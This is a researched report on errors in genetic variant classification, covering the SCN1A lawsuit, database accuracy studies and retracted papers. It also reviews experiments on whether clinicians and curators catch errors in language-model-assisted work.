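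Family testing multiplied the error, because once the laboratory had called the variant harmful, every relative who carried it received a diagnosis. The tests showed only that the relatives had inherited the same piece of DNA, but a long list of diagnosed relatives can look like confirmation that the variant causes disease. An ordinary heart examination showed whether it had made anyone ill.

Wrong diagnoses of long QT syndrome are common. Mayo Clinic reported that 40% of patients who arrived with the diagnosis left without it. The MDedge article *Long QT syndrome overdiagnosis persists* reports a lower rate in a later Mayo series, 290 of 1,841 patients (16%). A misleading genetic result was one of five causes, along with mistakes such as misreading the heart tracing, so variant classification explains only some of these cases.

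### The SCN1A lawsuit

The third case, *Williams v. Quest Diagnostics*, concerns a boy with severe epilepsy who was taking carbamazepine, a drug that blocks sodium channels. Faults in *SCN1A*, a gene for a sodium channel in the brain, can cause Dravet syndrome, and children with this syndrome should not take such drugs. The boy's mother, Amy Williams, argued that the testing company Athena Diagnostics should have classified his *SCN1A* variant as pathogenic and that his doctors would then have changed his treatment. The main dates come from the final ruling of the US District Court for the District of South Carolina, *Belser v. Quest Diagnostics, Inc* (2020), which is named after a later representative of the boy's estate.

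| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2006 | The boy's neurologist suspects Dravet syndrome |
| December 2006 | Still unsure of the diagnosis, he adds carbamazepine because other drugs have not worked |
| March 2007 | A paper with three Athena co-authors links the variant to Dravet syndrome |
| June 2007 | Athena classifies the variant as a VUS, citing an "absence of published studies" |
| January 2008 | The boy dies after a seizure, aged two |
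| April 2009 | Athena's internal list shows the variant as disease-associated |
| September 2014 | Williams requests the report through a genetic counsellor, who learns of the change |
| January 2015 | Athena issues a revised report |
| February 2016 | Williams sues |
| November 2020 | The court rules for the laboratory |

The dispute was partly about how much weight to give evidence from one patient. Researchers had already found the variant in another child with the disease, apparently as a new mutation that neither parent carried. This is strong evidence only if the man they tested is the biological father, which nobody had confirmed. Athena's laboratory director testified that the company waited for a 2010 paper that settled the question. Under today's standard, a confirmed new mutation is strong evidence by default and an assumed one is moderate evidence, a difference of 2 points.

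Williams's expert, Robert Cook-Deegan, argued that the real failure was clerical. When Athena changed its internal list in April 2009, it cited the March 2007 paper and unpublished data, both predating the boy's report. This weakens the company's account, because the 2010 paper had not yet appeared. Athena's expert, Nancy Spinner, replied that a single earlier patient with unconfirmed paternity justified classifying the variant as a VUS.

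The judge sided with Athena. She held that deciding whether published evidence is sufficient is a professional judgement, and that no reasonable jury could find the VUS classification wrong. She also found no evidence that the neurologist had received the report. Athena had faxed and mailed it to the geneticist who ordered the test, but he did not remember reading it. Most specialists who commented publicly also thought a VUS was appropriate in 2007, according to *What A Mess* (2020), a genetic counsellor's account of the case on The DNA Exchange.

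This is therefore not a proven misclassification, but the delay in correcting the report is much better established. Nearly six years passed between the change to Athena's list and the revised report, which the company issued only because the family had asked. ClinVar would not have helped either, because neither of its two entries for the variant in 2020 gave a classification.

A language model that searched the literature in June 2007 might well have found the paper that Athena overlooked in its report. It would also have had to notice that nobody had confirmed paternity and therefore give the evidence less weight. The model tests described earlier suggest that this is much harder than finding the paper.

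### How many published and archived classifications are wrong

Such cases are not rare. In 2011, Bell, Dinwiddie and colleagues tested a method of screening for severe recessive childhood diseases and checked the disease mutations they found against the literature. They concluded that 27% of the mutations cited in the literature were common harmless variants or had wrong annotations.

Some of these errors have had irreversible consequences. Heidi Rehm, a geneticist who also worked on the cardiomyopathy study, told The Atlantic about one case (*Why Human Genetics Research Is Full of Costly Mistakes*, 2015). After discovering a mistake, she contacted the doctor to ask about the baby and learned that the parents had ended the pregnancy.

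Databases have improved since then, though not equally. *ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time* (Sharo, Zou and colleagues, 2023) tested both databases on 2,504 adults from the 1000 Genomes Project, an international collection of sequenced DNA. The study looked for people whose variants, according to each database, should have given them one of 48 metabolic diseases that California screens for at birth. Together, these diseases affect about 1 in 3,200 people, so a group of this size should include fewer than one patient. Nearly every apparent patient therefore points to a wrong database entry.

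HGMD's entries implied about a hundred times as many patients as ClinVar's. Both databases became more accurate over six years, but ClinVar's pathogenic entries were reclassified six times as often as HGMD's, which probably explains much of the difference in implied patients. HGMD takes its variants directly from papers and doesn't record benign or uncertain ones. A language model that collected authors' claims without checking them against other evidence would probably reproduce HGMD's errors. The method detects only false claims of disease, so it can't estimate how many harmful variants either database misses.

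A 2025 study of hearing loss, *GDC*, combined several databases and found 35,702 variants listed as pathogenic or likely pathogenic in at least one source. Of these, 22% were listed as benign or uncertain in another. The researchers reclassified 640 of HGMD's disease variants as benign or likely benign, in all but four cases at least partly because the variant was too common or had appeared in several people without the disease. As in the cardiomyopathy case, the corrections came mostly from new population data rather than from a closer reading of the papers.

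Citations can be wrong even where the class is right. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Pilot Meta-research on Evolving Evidence Behind Genetic Variant (Re)Classification*, checked the papers that ClinVar entries cite for seven variants in *BRCA1* and *BRCA2*. Laboratories had moved all seven from VUS to pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Papers that covered several of the variants counted once for each, which gave 339 citations. Of these, 274 supported a "pathogenic" entry, and the papers classified the variants as follows:

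| What the cited paper contains | Citations |
|---|---|
| Calls the variant pathogenic | 83 |
| Calls it likely pathogenic | 5 |
| Calls it a VUS | 75 |
| Mentions it without a class | 76 |
| Does not mention it | 35 |

This is less serious than it looks, because a paper can supply good evidence without classifying the variant, for example by reporting an experiment, and a curator may reasonably combine several papers that each classified it as a VUS. Ma and colleagues also chose variants whose classification had changed, so older papers would be expected to differ from newer entries. In 41 of all 339 citations (12%), the team found no mention of the variant in the cited paper, even after checking the figures, tables and supplements. These citations are harder to explain, although a curator might cite such a paper for background on the gene or method.

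If that 12% holds more widely, about one in eight papers cited in ClinVar will contain nothing on the variant under review. A model in a pipeline that starts from these citations must be able to report when a paper has no information on the variant. The Baylor test included few such papers, and the AcmGENTIC test included none.

ClinVar records can also link a variant to the wrong disease. Some variants in *APOB* cause high cholesterol and others cause low cholesterol. *The Spectrum of Genetic Causes of Familial Hypercholesterolemia Phenotype* reports that, as of December 2025, more than 60% of the gene's variants in ClinVar were wrongly linked to both. ClinVar listed 4,689 *APOB* variants, so the error affects more than 2,800 records. For *PCSK9*, another cholesterol gene, the figure was under 10%. A model that retrieved only the word "pathogenic" from such a record could link the variant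 to high cholesterol when the evidence supports low cholesterol, or the reverse.

### Retracted and fabricated papers

A classification can also rest on a retracted paper. Hou reported in *Genetics Articles Retracted at Higher Rate than Other Disciplines* that about 0.15% of genetics articles are retracted, roughly four times the rate for all disciplines. In *Retraction of flawed research articles*, Dal-Ré and Ayuso (2019) counted 1,582 retracted genetics articles. If a variant's classification depends on five papers and each has a 0.15% chance of retraction, the chance that at least one is retracted is about 0.7%. The true figure could be quite different, because the 0.15% rate covers all of genetics and not just the case reports and experiments that curators use.

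The most common reason for retraction in genetics is duplication, which could lead a curator or model to count the same patient twice for PS4. Fabrication is worse because careful reading may not reveal it. A model can introduce false evidence by accurately extracting an invented enzyme measurement.

Expert review doesn't reliably remove such papers. *Retracted Publications Referenced in Clinical Guidelines* (Besançon, Cabanac and Weber-Boer) examined guidelines from 1991 to 2025 and found references to retracted work, some of it cited after the retraction. Like variant databases, guidelines depend on experts who summarise papers and then move on to other work. If a journal retracts a paper behind a ClinVar entry, the submitter has to notice and update the entry. A pipeline could automatically check every citation against a list of retractions. This would be one of the easier improvements,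 but it would not catch a fabricated paper that nobody has exposed.

### Why corrections travel slowly

A wrong entry in a database can affect the classification of other variants. Sharo and colleagues describe two direct routes through the 2015 standard. PS1, a strong code, applies when a new variant makes the same change to the protein as a known pathogenic one. PM5, a moderate code, applies when it makes a different change at the same position. Errors can also spread indirectly, because developers train and test prediction software on the variants in these databases, and curators use its predictions as evidence.

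Suppose a laboratory finds a new variant at the same position as one that ClinVar wrongly lists as pathogenic. The new variant has 3 points from other evidence. PM5 adds 2 and a prediction influenced by the wrong entry adds 1, so the total reaches 6 and the laboratory classifies the variant as likely pathogenic. If someone later corrects the original entry, the new variant keeps its classification until a curator reviews it again. Other laboratories may have copied either classification by then, and each copy needs its own correction.

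Reports that doctors already hold are harder to correct than database entries. A database can replace an entry in a day, but copies of a report may be in a hospital file, a relative's file and the notes of a doctor who has since retired. In families with cardiomyopathy, every relative who was tested for the reclassified variant needs an amended report. When a laboratory does pass on a change, it usually contacts the doctor who ordered the test, who then has to find the patient. In the *SCN1A* case, even the original report got no further than that doctor's practice.

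It is also unclear who must start this process. Manrai and colleagues note that laboratories often tell the referring doctor when a variant moves from pathogenic to benign but are not obliged to. US federal rules require a laboratory to issue a corrected report promptly when it detects an error. In the *SCN1A* case, Spinner argued that a classification that was reasonable when made is not an error, so a later change did not trigger the rule. She also thought it acceptable for Athena to wait for a request, since patients move, evidence keeps changing and laboratories test very many samples.

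Her distinction could matter for language models. If a model misread a paper that was available at the time, the original report was wrong when it was issued, and calling the correction an update would be hard to defend. But the laboratory first has to discover the misreading, and would then need to know which other reports relied on the same model. Otherwise it could correct one patient's result and leave the same mistake in many others.

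### Why a language model's error would leave little trace

A language model could already have caused a case like these, but it would be hard to find in public records. A ClinVar entry need not show the evidence for a variant or name the software that extracted it. The classification is published under the name of the laboratory or person who signed it. If a curator accepted a model's incorrect summary, the entry would look the same as one from a curator who had misread the paper unaided.

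It is hard to tell from the type of mistake whether a model or a person made it. People also read the wrong row of a table, count a family twice or confuse old and new variant names. An invented reference would point more strongly to a model, but a model can also cite a real paper and describe it wrongly. Running the model again might not show whether it made the mistake, because its answers can vary between runs and the vendor may have replaced it.

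Laboratories' internal records could provide better evidence, but outsiders seldom see them. According to Cook-Deegan, Athena first disclosed that it had a mutation update committee in a deposition in December 2019, nearly four years after Williams sued. Documents showing when the company had changed the classification followed in January 2020. If the company had used a model and kept no record of its output, no such documents would have existed.

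Teams that check for errors may still dismiss some that matter later. *Precision Grounding*, a 2025 study of model-written variant summaries, treats an inappropriate evidence code as clinically negligible if the overall verdict stays correct. That is sensible for the current patient's report, but if the laboratory stores the wrong code, its points remain in the variant's total, and the next piece of evidence may push the variant over a threshold it should not have reached.

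Errors made by language models may also not have had time to surface. The cardiomyopathy errors took about a decade to come to light, and laboratories have had capable language models only since 2023. Mistakes are most likely to be noticed when they lead to a dramatic wrong diagnosis, as in the long QT family. If a pipeline misses a paper and leaves a harmful variant as a VUS, no one may ever notice, because the patient receives an inconclusive result and has no reason to suspect that a better one was possible.

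## Experiments on whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

Developers of nearly all the tools described so far expect an expert to check the output. How much this protects against the model's errors depends on how many of them reviewers miss, and nobody appears to have measured this for gene or variant curation. Two studies have compared geneticists' work with and without a language model, but neither tested whether the geneticists would notice planted errors. The experiments with deliberately wrong advice come from other parts of medicine.

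### Eight analysts and the Evidence Aggregator

Twede, Conard and colleagues, from Microsoft, the Broad Institute and other institutions, built the *Evidence Aggregator* for analysts looking for the cause of a patient's rare disease. The analyst enters a gene, and the tool searches PubMed for openly available papers. A keyword filter and a language model each classify a paper as relevant or not from its title and abstract, and a second run of the model decides if the two results differ. The model, GPT-4 Turbo in most of the tests, then reads the full text and tables. It lists each patient who has a variant in the gene, with their symptoms, whether one or both gene copies carry the variant, and how the patient inherited it. The analyst sees a table with one row per patient and variant, and links to the papers.

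The tool was better at finding variants than at linking them to the right patients. It found 78% of the patient-variant pairs in the benchmark, and 77% of the pairs it reported were correct. It gave the correct number of affected gene copies 92% of the time, but the correct inheritance only 77% of the time. An analyst who trusted the inheritance column could easily mistake an inherited variant for a new mutation, which would be much stronger evidence that the variant causes disease.

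These figures come from an answer key that the team had corrected with the tool's help. The tool and the original human curators persistently disagreed on 470 points, and reviewers who did not know which answer was whose sided with the tool on half of them. The tool thus helped find many errors in the unaided curation. But the reviewers re-examined only the disagreements, so any mistake the tool and the curators shared is still in the key and counts as correct.

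Eight analysts with 1 to 10 years of experience then tried the tool on unsolved cases. They worked for an hour without it on one day and an hour with it on another. With the tool, the average time per case fell 34%, from 27.2 to 17.9 minutes. The analysts also opened more papers, 6.0 on average instead of 2.5.

Practice may explain part of the time saving, because the session without the tool always came first. Two of the eight analysts also co-wrote the study. More importantly, the team planted no errors and did not measure accuracy, which would have been difficult because the cases had no known answers. Every analyst was willing to tolerate some errors, and most explained that they would double-check the information anyway. The study recorded how many papers they opened, but not whether they found the mistakes in the table.

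### A larger genomics study

Zheng and colleagues, who built the AI agent ClinGeX, measured accuracy in a randomised study. They had 15 genetic analysts classify 45 real variants. Each analyst handled three variants unaided, three with the ordinary DeepSeek chatbot and three with ClinGeX. An answer counted as correct only if it had the right class and included every evidence code that an expert panel had chosen, each at a strength within one level of the panel's.

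| Help available | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 10 of 45 (22.2%) |
| DeepSeek | 7 of 45 (15.6%) |
| ClinGeX | 23 of 45 (51.1%) |

When analysts used ClinGeX, the share of their codes that the panel's answer didn't support was also about 10 percentage points lower than when they worked unaided. By the analysts' own estimates, the median time per variant fell from 60 to 15 minutes. The score with DeepSeek was lower by three answers, a difference that could easily be chance. Zheng and colleagues treat it as a sign of the harm that an unreliable chatbot can do, but it is fairer to conclude that access to a general chatbot didn't help.

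This comparison is the best evidence so far that a well-designed tool can make variant analysts more accurate, but it gives little information about how well they check the tool. Analysts using ClinGeX still chose the wrong class for 16 of the 45 variants, and the comparison does not show whether the tool misled them or they overruled a correct answer.

In a later one-month trial, 11 senior analysts used ClinGeX on 96 tasks they chose themselves. They fully adopted its conclusion in 70 tasks, partly in 21 and rejected it in 5. High adoption could mean that the tool was accurate or that reviewers had stopped checking. In one task, ClinGeX detected a human error in ClinVar, where an entry for a variant in *LRP6* cited a family that carried a different variant in the same gene.

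### Doctors given wrong advice

Automation bias means accepting a machine's suggestion that one's own reading of the evidence would have shown to be wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested for it in 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

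Doctors in the group with flawed advice put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. Average scores on a broader measure of diagnostic reasoning were 73.3% and 84.9%. Both comparisons include the three cases in which everyone received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap in correct diagnoses was about 29 percentage points on the three cases where one group received flawed advice. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

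All 44 doctors had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped, only that it was not enough. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *From model failure to system harm* describes a larger randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) that does address this second question. Systematically biased AI advice lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them image-based explanations of the advice gave no significant protection.

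The clearest evidence on experience comes from radiology. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, gives the results:

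| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a laboratory could not identify its weaker reviewers by watching them use a tool that is usually right. When the suggestion was wrong, more experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones were right less than half the time. Grading a mammogram is similar to grading evidence strength because in both tasks the next category up or down can often seem defensible.

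People also follow wrong advice from other people. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inaccurate advice reduced participants' accuracy whatever the label. A senior curator who signs off a junior colleague's draft therefore faces a similar risk, but a single language model may write the drafts for many laboratories.

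### Whether a warning helps

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a possible remedy in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They gave 72 doctors trained to use AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and a numeric rating for each recommendation, produced by three language models from different families. The doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

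The same idea would suit curation, where a second and third model could rate each proposed code. But the trial probably overstates how well this would work, because the researchers had inserted the errors and the other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. When a paper is confusing, or its controls are in a supplementary file, all the models may misread it in the same way, and the traffic light would then be green for the errors that most need a warning.

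### When a citation seems to support the answer

Many curation tools show the passage behind each finding, on the assumption that reviewers will check it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how doctors respond to such passages. Forty-six doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on skin disease. They answered each question unaided, then saw the answer from a system called CORA and the texts it cited. They judged whether each text supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. CORA made the errors itself, which makes them more realistic than planted ones.

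Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Their response to CORA's advice depended heavily on the citations:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong at first: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, doctor right at first: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

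The size of the effect is uncertain because the bottom row covers only 48 decisions and Chanda and colleagues did not assign citations at random. Its direction is still worrying for curation. The researchers suggest that a text about the right disease or drug can look like proof even when it lacks the fact needed to settle the question. GPT-4o may have accepted unmet codes in CGBench for the same reason, and a reviewer who sees a real quotation about the right variant could repeat the model's mistake.

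The published counts also give a rough estimate of the share of errors that get past a reviewer. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the doctor's final answer was wrong in 61 of those, or 66%. In 44 of the 61, the doctor had been wrong before seeing CORA's answer, so the advice caused only the other 17. For a patient, though, it makes no difference whether the reviewer was misled or was already wrong. Curators might do better, since they can open the paper and spend an hour on it, while the doctors had only the cited texts. Even so, the 66% is a reason to distrust any safety estimate that assumes reviewers will catch most errors.

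### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers can come to rely on a fluent summary instead of reading the paper. At NYU Langone Health, resident doctors edited summaries of 100 hospital stays, some written by a language model and some by doctors. The AI summaries contained more errors, but the residents edited them less, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. The residents did not know which drafts came from the model, so trust in AI can't explain the result. More likely, the polished writing gave them fewer reasons to check, and they had only three minutes for each pair of summaries.

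Checking also takes more work in curation than in most of these experiments. A curator can read a model's summary in under a minute, but verifying its evidence strength may mean counting control variants in a supplementary spreadsheet. People defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed.

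A suggested code can also anchor the reviewer, keeping the final judgement close to the first figure they saw. If the tool proposes PS3 at strong, a curator will naturally ask whether "strong" is defensible. A curator who started from the paper would ask what strength the controls support and might arrive at moderate, a difference of 2 points. Doctors were also more likely to defer to a model's recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The doctors in the CORA study always answered first, which gave them some protection that a curator who opens a finished draft lacks.

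Reviewers probably become less vigilant as errors become rarer. If a curator checks 20 summaries a week and 1 in 50 has an error that matters, the curator will see such an error about once every two or three weeks, and checking will seem less necessary after each summary that turns out to be correct. The trials that gave participants wrong advice could not reproduce these conditions, because 30% to 50% of their cases contained errors, which gave participants many chances to become suspicious. Reviewers of a more accurate tool may therefore miss a larger share of its errors, which is one argument for routinely planting errors to test whether reviewers catch them.

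Vigilance does not help with papers that the tool never found. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar pattern in aviation and monitoring, where people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* notes that faulty computer prompts in mammography have caused readers to miss cancers that they had found unaided.

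The Evidence Aggregator's team identified 392 relevant papers for 45 genes, but only 133 were openly available under a suitable licence. The tool's 97% success rate at finding papers applies to those 133. An analyst who relied on its table alone would therefore see about a third of the relevant literature, with no sign that the rest was missing.

Reviewers can find evidence that the model missed in a paper if they read the paper themselves. In *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence* (2026), a curator checked AI-drafted records of two genetics papers claim by claim and added evidence that the drafts had left out. The drafts were most reliable for specific, directly stated claims and less reliable for conclusions that depended on several parts of the paper. But checking drafts this way takes much of the time they were supposed to save.

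### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also become worse at the work they are supposed to check. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible polyps. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

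Critics pointed out that the study was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the total number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The study justifies looking for the same effect elsewhere, but it does not establish that AI caused the decline.

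Trainees who start with AI drafts may never acquire the skill that experienced curators could lose, a problem medical educators call "never-skilling". The US National Society of Genetic Counselors (NSGC) summarised several proposed remedies in a 2026 newsletter. One is to have trainees reach a basic standard without AI before they use it. Another is "commit then compare", in which the trainee records a judgement before seeing the AI's.

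Both proposals make sense for curation, where people learn to recognise a weak control group or a duplicated family by reading many papers in full. Committing first should also reduce anchoring. But it loses most of the time the model saves, so laboratories under pressure will be tempted to drop it for everyone except trainees. No study appears to have measured whether curators lose skill after using a language model, or whether trainees fail to develop it.

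### When assistance helps anyway

Assistance can improve results overall if most of the advice is right, even though wrong advice does harm. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a randomised study in which 17 research staff extracted side effects of immune therapy from clinical notes, a task fairly close to curation. With AI assistance, they were more accurate and the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds.

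*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 studies, not all of them medical. People with AI outperformed people alone in 85% of the studies, but on average they did slightly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites two meta-analyses of language models in medicine, in which assisted clinicians did better on average at several kinds of diagnostic task. The size of the benefit varied widely, and the underlying studies had a substantial risk of bias.

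Zwaan and colleagues made a related objection to Qazi's first trial, which NSGC also summarises. They argue that doctors should not be uniformly sceptical of AI, and that the right amount of trust depends on how accurate each side is and whether the two make different mistakes. A simple model makes this concrete. Let *u* be the reviewer's error rate when working alone and *e* the model's error rate. Let *a* be the share of cases in which a mistaken reviewer accepts a correct suggestion, and *b* the share in which a correct reviewer accepts a wrong one. If the reviewer's and the model's errors are independent, assistance improves accuracy when:

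u × a × (1 − e) > (1 − u) × b × e

In the CORA study, *a* was about 0.64 and *b* about 0.35. The doctors in the study were wrong 29% of the time, so they would benefit from any model that is wrong in less than about 43% of cases. A curator who is wrong only 5% of the time would need a model that is wrong in less than about 9% of cases, because a better reviewer has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers that the model could change.

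By this rough standard, a careful curator might benefit from o4-mini's suggestions on the direction of the evidence but would probably do better without its suggestions on strength. In the AcmGENTIC test, the model reversed the direction in about 4% of the papers it judged and assigned the wrong strength in about two-thirds.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for AI assistance is a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas.

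Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and did not raise more false alarms. In earlier results from the trial, AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were 12% less common with AI, although the difference could be due to chance.

Dratsch's radiologists did badly on this same task when the suggestions were wrong. The two results are compatible because Dratsch measured the effect of wrong advice, while the Swedish trial measured the overall effect of a system that was usually right. The trial is good evidence that human review of AI output can work in routine care, but variant curation lacks several of the features that made this possible.

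The radiologist and the AI look at the same images, so the radiologist can still find a cancer that the AI did not mark. A curator who receives a model's selection of papers can't find the ones it missed without repeating the search. The Swedish system also had one narrow task and produced a score, which the screening programme used to decide where a second radiologist was needed. Curation tools perform many tasks at once and usually give a single reviewer a finished argument, including for the variants closest to a threshold.

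The most important difference is that Gommers and colleagues could count the failures in both groups, because a biopsy confirms a cancer within weeks and most cancers that radiologists miss become apparent within a few years. A misclassified variant may stay in the databases for a decade, as the heart-muscle variants did. The usual standard for judging curation is another expert's reading of the same papers. A comparable trial would need variants whose status later became clear from independent evidence, such as population data or tests of relatives, and reviewers who had access only to what was known before that evidence appeared.

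## The backlog and errors of human curation, and how the two risks compare

Whether a laboratory should accept a language model's errors depends partly on how they compare with the problems of human curation. Human curation is slow, curators disagree and make mistakes, and patients are often left with an uncertain result that nobody looks at again.

### The size of the backlog

ClinVar held 4,487,623 variants in April 2026, from 6,811,568 submissions by 3,332 submitters. Its published totals don't include a count of VUS. In *Reclassification of variants of uncertain significance through integrated data aggregation*, Kitsoulis, Paschou and colleagues counted 2,257,292 in a copy of the database from 7 April. They work for the company that makes VarSome, a commercial tool for interpreting variants. If their count is right, about half of the variants in ClinVar are VUS.

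ClinGen's expert panels had classified about 11,500 variants by then, or one for every 200 VUS, with help from more than 2,700 contributors in 76 countries, by Riggs's count. The total was 5,161 in January 2024, so the panels have been adding roughly 2,800 a year. At that rate, they would need about 800 years to classify the VUS already in ClinVar. Nobody expects them to classify them all, because panels concentrate on difficult variants and leave routine ones to laboratories.

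Grading genes also takes time. By January 2024, ClinGen's panels had graded 2,480 links between genes and diseases, according to *Generating Clinical-Grade Gene–Disease Validity Classifications Through the ClinGen Data Platforms*. *The ClinGen Syndromic Disorders Gene Curation Expert Panel* describes one panel that graded 111 in four years.

The backlog is growing about as fast as the database. *ClinVar Database Evolution and Impact on Potential Pathogenic Germline Variant Reporting* compared ClinVar's entries for 24 cancer genes in March 2022 and March 2024. The number of variants of uncertain significance (VUS) rose by 51.6%, or 34,615 variants. Laboratories settled thousands of variants in those two years, but the VUS share stayed at about 77%. That share is higher than a simple count would give, because the study required two submitters or an expert panel before it accepted a variant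 as pathogenic.

### Hours of work

Estimates of the time needed to assess a variant range from minutes to most of a day. In *Prevalence of pathogenic/likely pathogenic variants in the 24 cancer genes*, reviewers took a median of 30 minutes to read the literature on a variant and judge the criteria, and an hour for the first variant in each gene. These times exclude the second reviewer's check and any disagreements. An older study, *Identification of Medically Actionable Secondary Findings in the 1000 Genomes*, reports about 1.5 hours of literature screening per variant. The few variants that passed then took each of two experts about an hour. *PathOS*, which concerns tumour testing, reports that gathering the evidence on a new variant takes half an hour to five hours.

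Reviewing every VUS in VarSome's count once, at 30 minutes each, would take 1.1 million hours, or about 630 people working 1,800 hours each for a year. At 3.5 hours per variant, it would take about 4,400 people. During that year, some of the evidence would go out of date.

Most figures for the time that AI saves are estimates. *Exploring the strengths and limitations of AI-driven variant prioritization versus manual curation* puts manual work on hard immune-disease cases at 4 to 8 hours per patient, against 1 to 2 hours with AI, but the researchers based these figures on experience rather than a timed comparison. They also found that the AI tools ranked variants inconsistently when a case had no clear cause. *Balancing automation and expertise*, a British study of lupus genes, estimates 242 analyst hours with AI and 699 without. It assumes five minutes per variant, and the saving comes entirely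 from reviewing 2,906 variants instead of 8,391. The estimate is useful only if the 5,485 unreviewed variants were safe to skip.

### ClinGen's funding after 2026

In 2021, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) renewed ClinGen's three grants for a total of $73.2 million over five years (Zisk, 2021, *NIH awards $73m to continue building resource of genes and genomic variants*). Most of the money comes from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which paid between $13.7 million and $13.9 million a year from 2022 to 2024. One of the three grants, to Baylor and Stanford, was due to end on 30 June 2026 (NIH RePORTER, *Baylor College of Medicine/Stanford University Clinical Genome Resource (CLINGEN)*). Riggs says the whole consortium is funded "through 2026".

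It is unclear what will replace these grants, but the most likely source is a new round of NHGRI's programme for shared genomic resources. NIH expects to make six awards worth $30 million in total, according to its forecast, *Genomic Community Resources (U24 Clinical Trials Not Allowed)*. Applications would be due in January 2027, and projects would start in December 2027, 17 months after the Baylor and Stanford grant was due to end. ClinGen would have to compete for an award. No renewal or bridging award appears to be public as of early December 2026, although NIH may have extended the existing grants without an announcement.

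NIH seems to expect ClinGen to continue. On 3 December 2026 it invited applications to run expert panels, which must use ClinGen's procedures and software (NIH, 2026, *ClinGen Genomic Curation Expert Panels (R24 Clinical Trial Not Allowed)*). The maximum award is $175,000, down from $220,000 in the previous call (HigherGov, *ClinGen Genomic Curation Expert Panels (U24 Clinical Trial Not Allowed)*). NHGRI's budget may also shrink, from $663.2 million in 2026 to the $620 million the White House has proposed for 2027 (Hutter, 2026, *Director's Update*).

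Flat or falling budgets and a growing database make language models more attractive. NHGRI's *Genomic Community Resources U24 Program* (2025), the plan behind the forecast, covers running costs and the adoption of existing tools that lower costs, but not projects focused on developing new tools. Under these new rules, ClinGen could more easily adopt an existing model than build one around its panels' rules.

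### How often human curators disagree

Classifications of the same variant often differ between databases. The hearing-loss study *GDC* found 24,095 variants that were listed as pathogenic or likely pathogenic in at least one database and also classified in at least one other. Of these, 7,851 (33%) were listed as uncertain or benign in another database. A further 11,607 variants had a pathogenic label from one source and no classification from any other.

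Conflicts look rarer in ClinVar, mainly because most variants have only one submitter. *The Spectrum of Genetic Causes of Familial Hypercholesterolemia Phenotype* counts 1,236 conflicting variants among 10,810 (11%) in three cholesterol genes, with rates of 7% in *LDLR* and 17% in *APOB*. The rate must be higher among variants with at least two submitters, since only those can have conflicts. *Pathogenicity Prediction of Missense Variations in Hereditary Cancer Genes* reports more than 2,500 variants with conflicting labels in *BRCA1* and *BRCA2*, which laboratories test very often.

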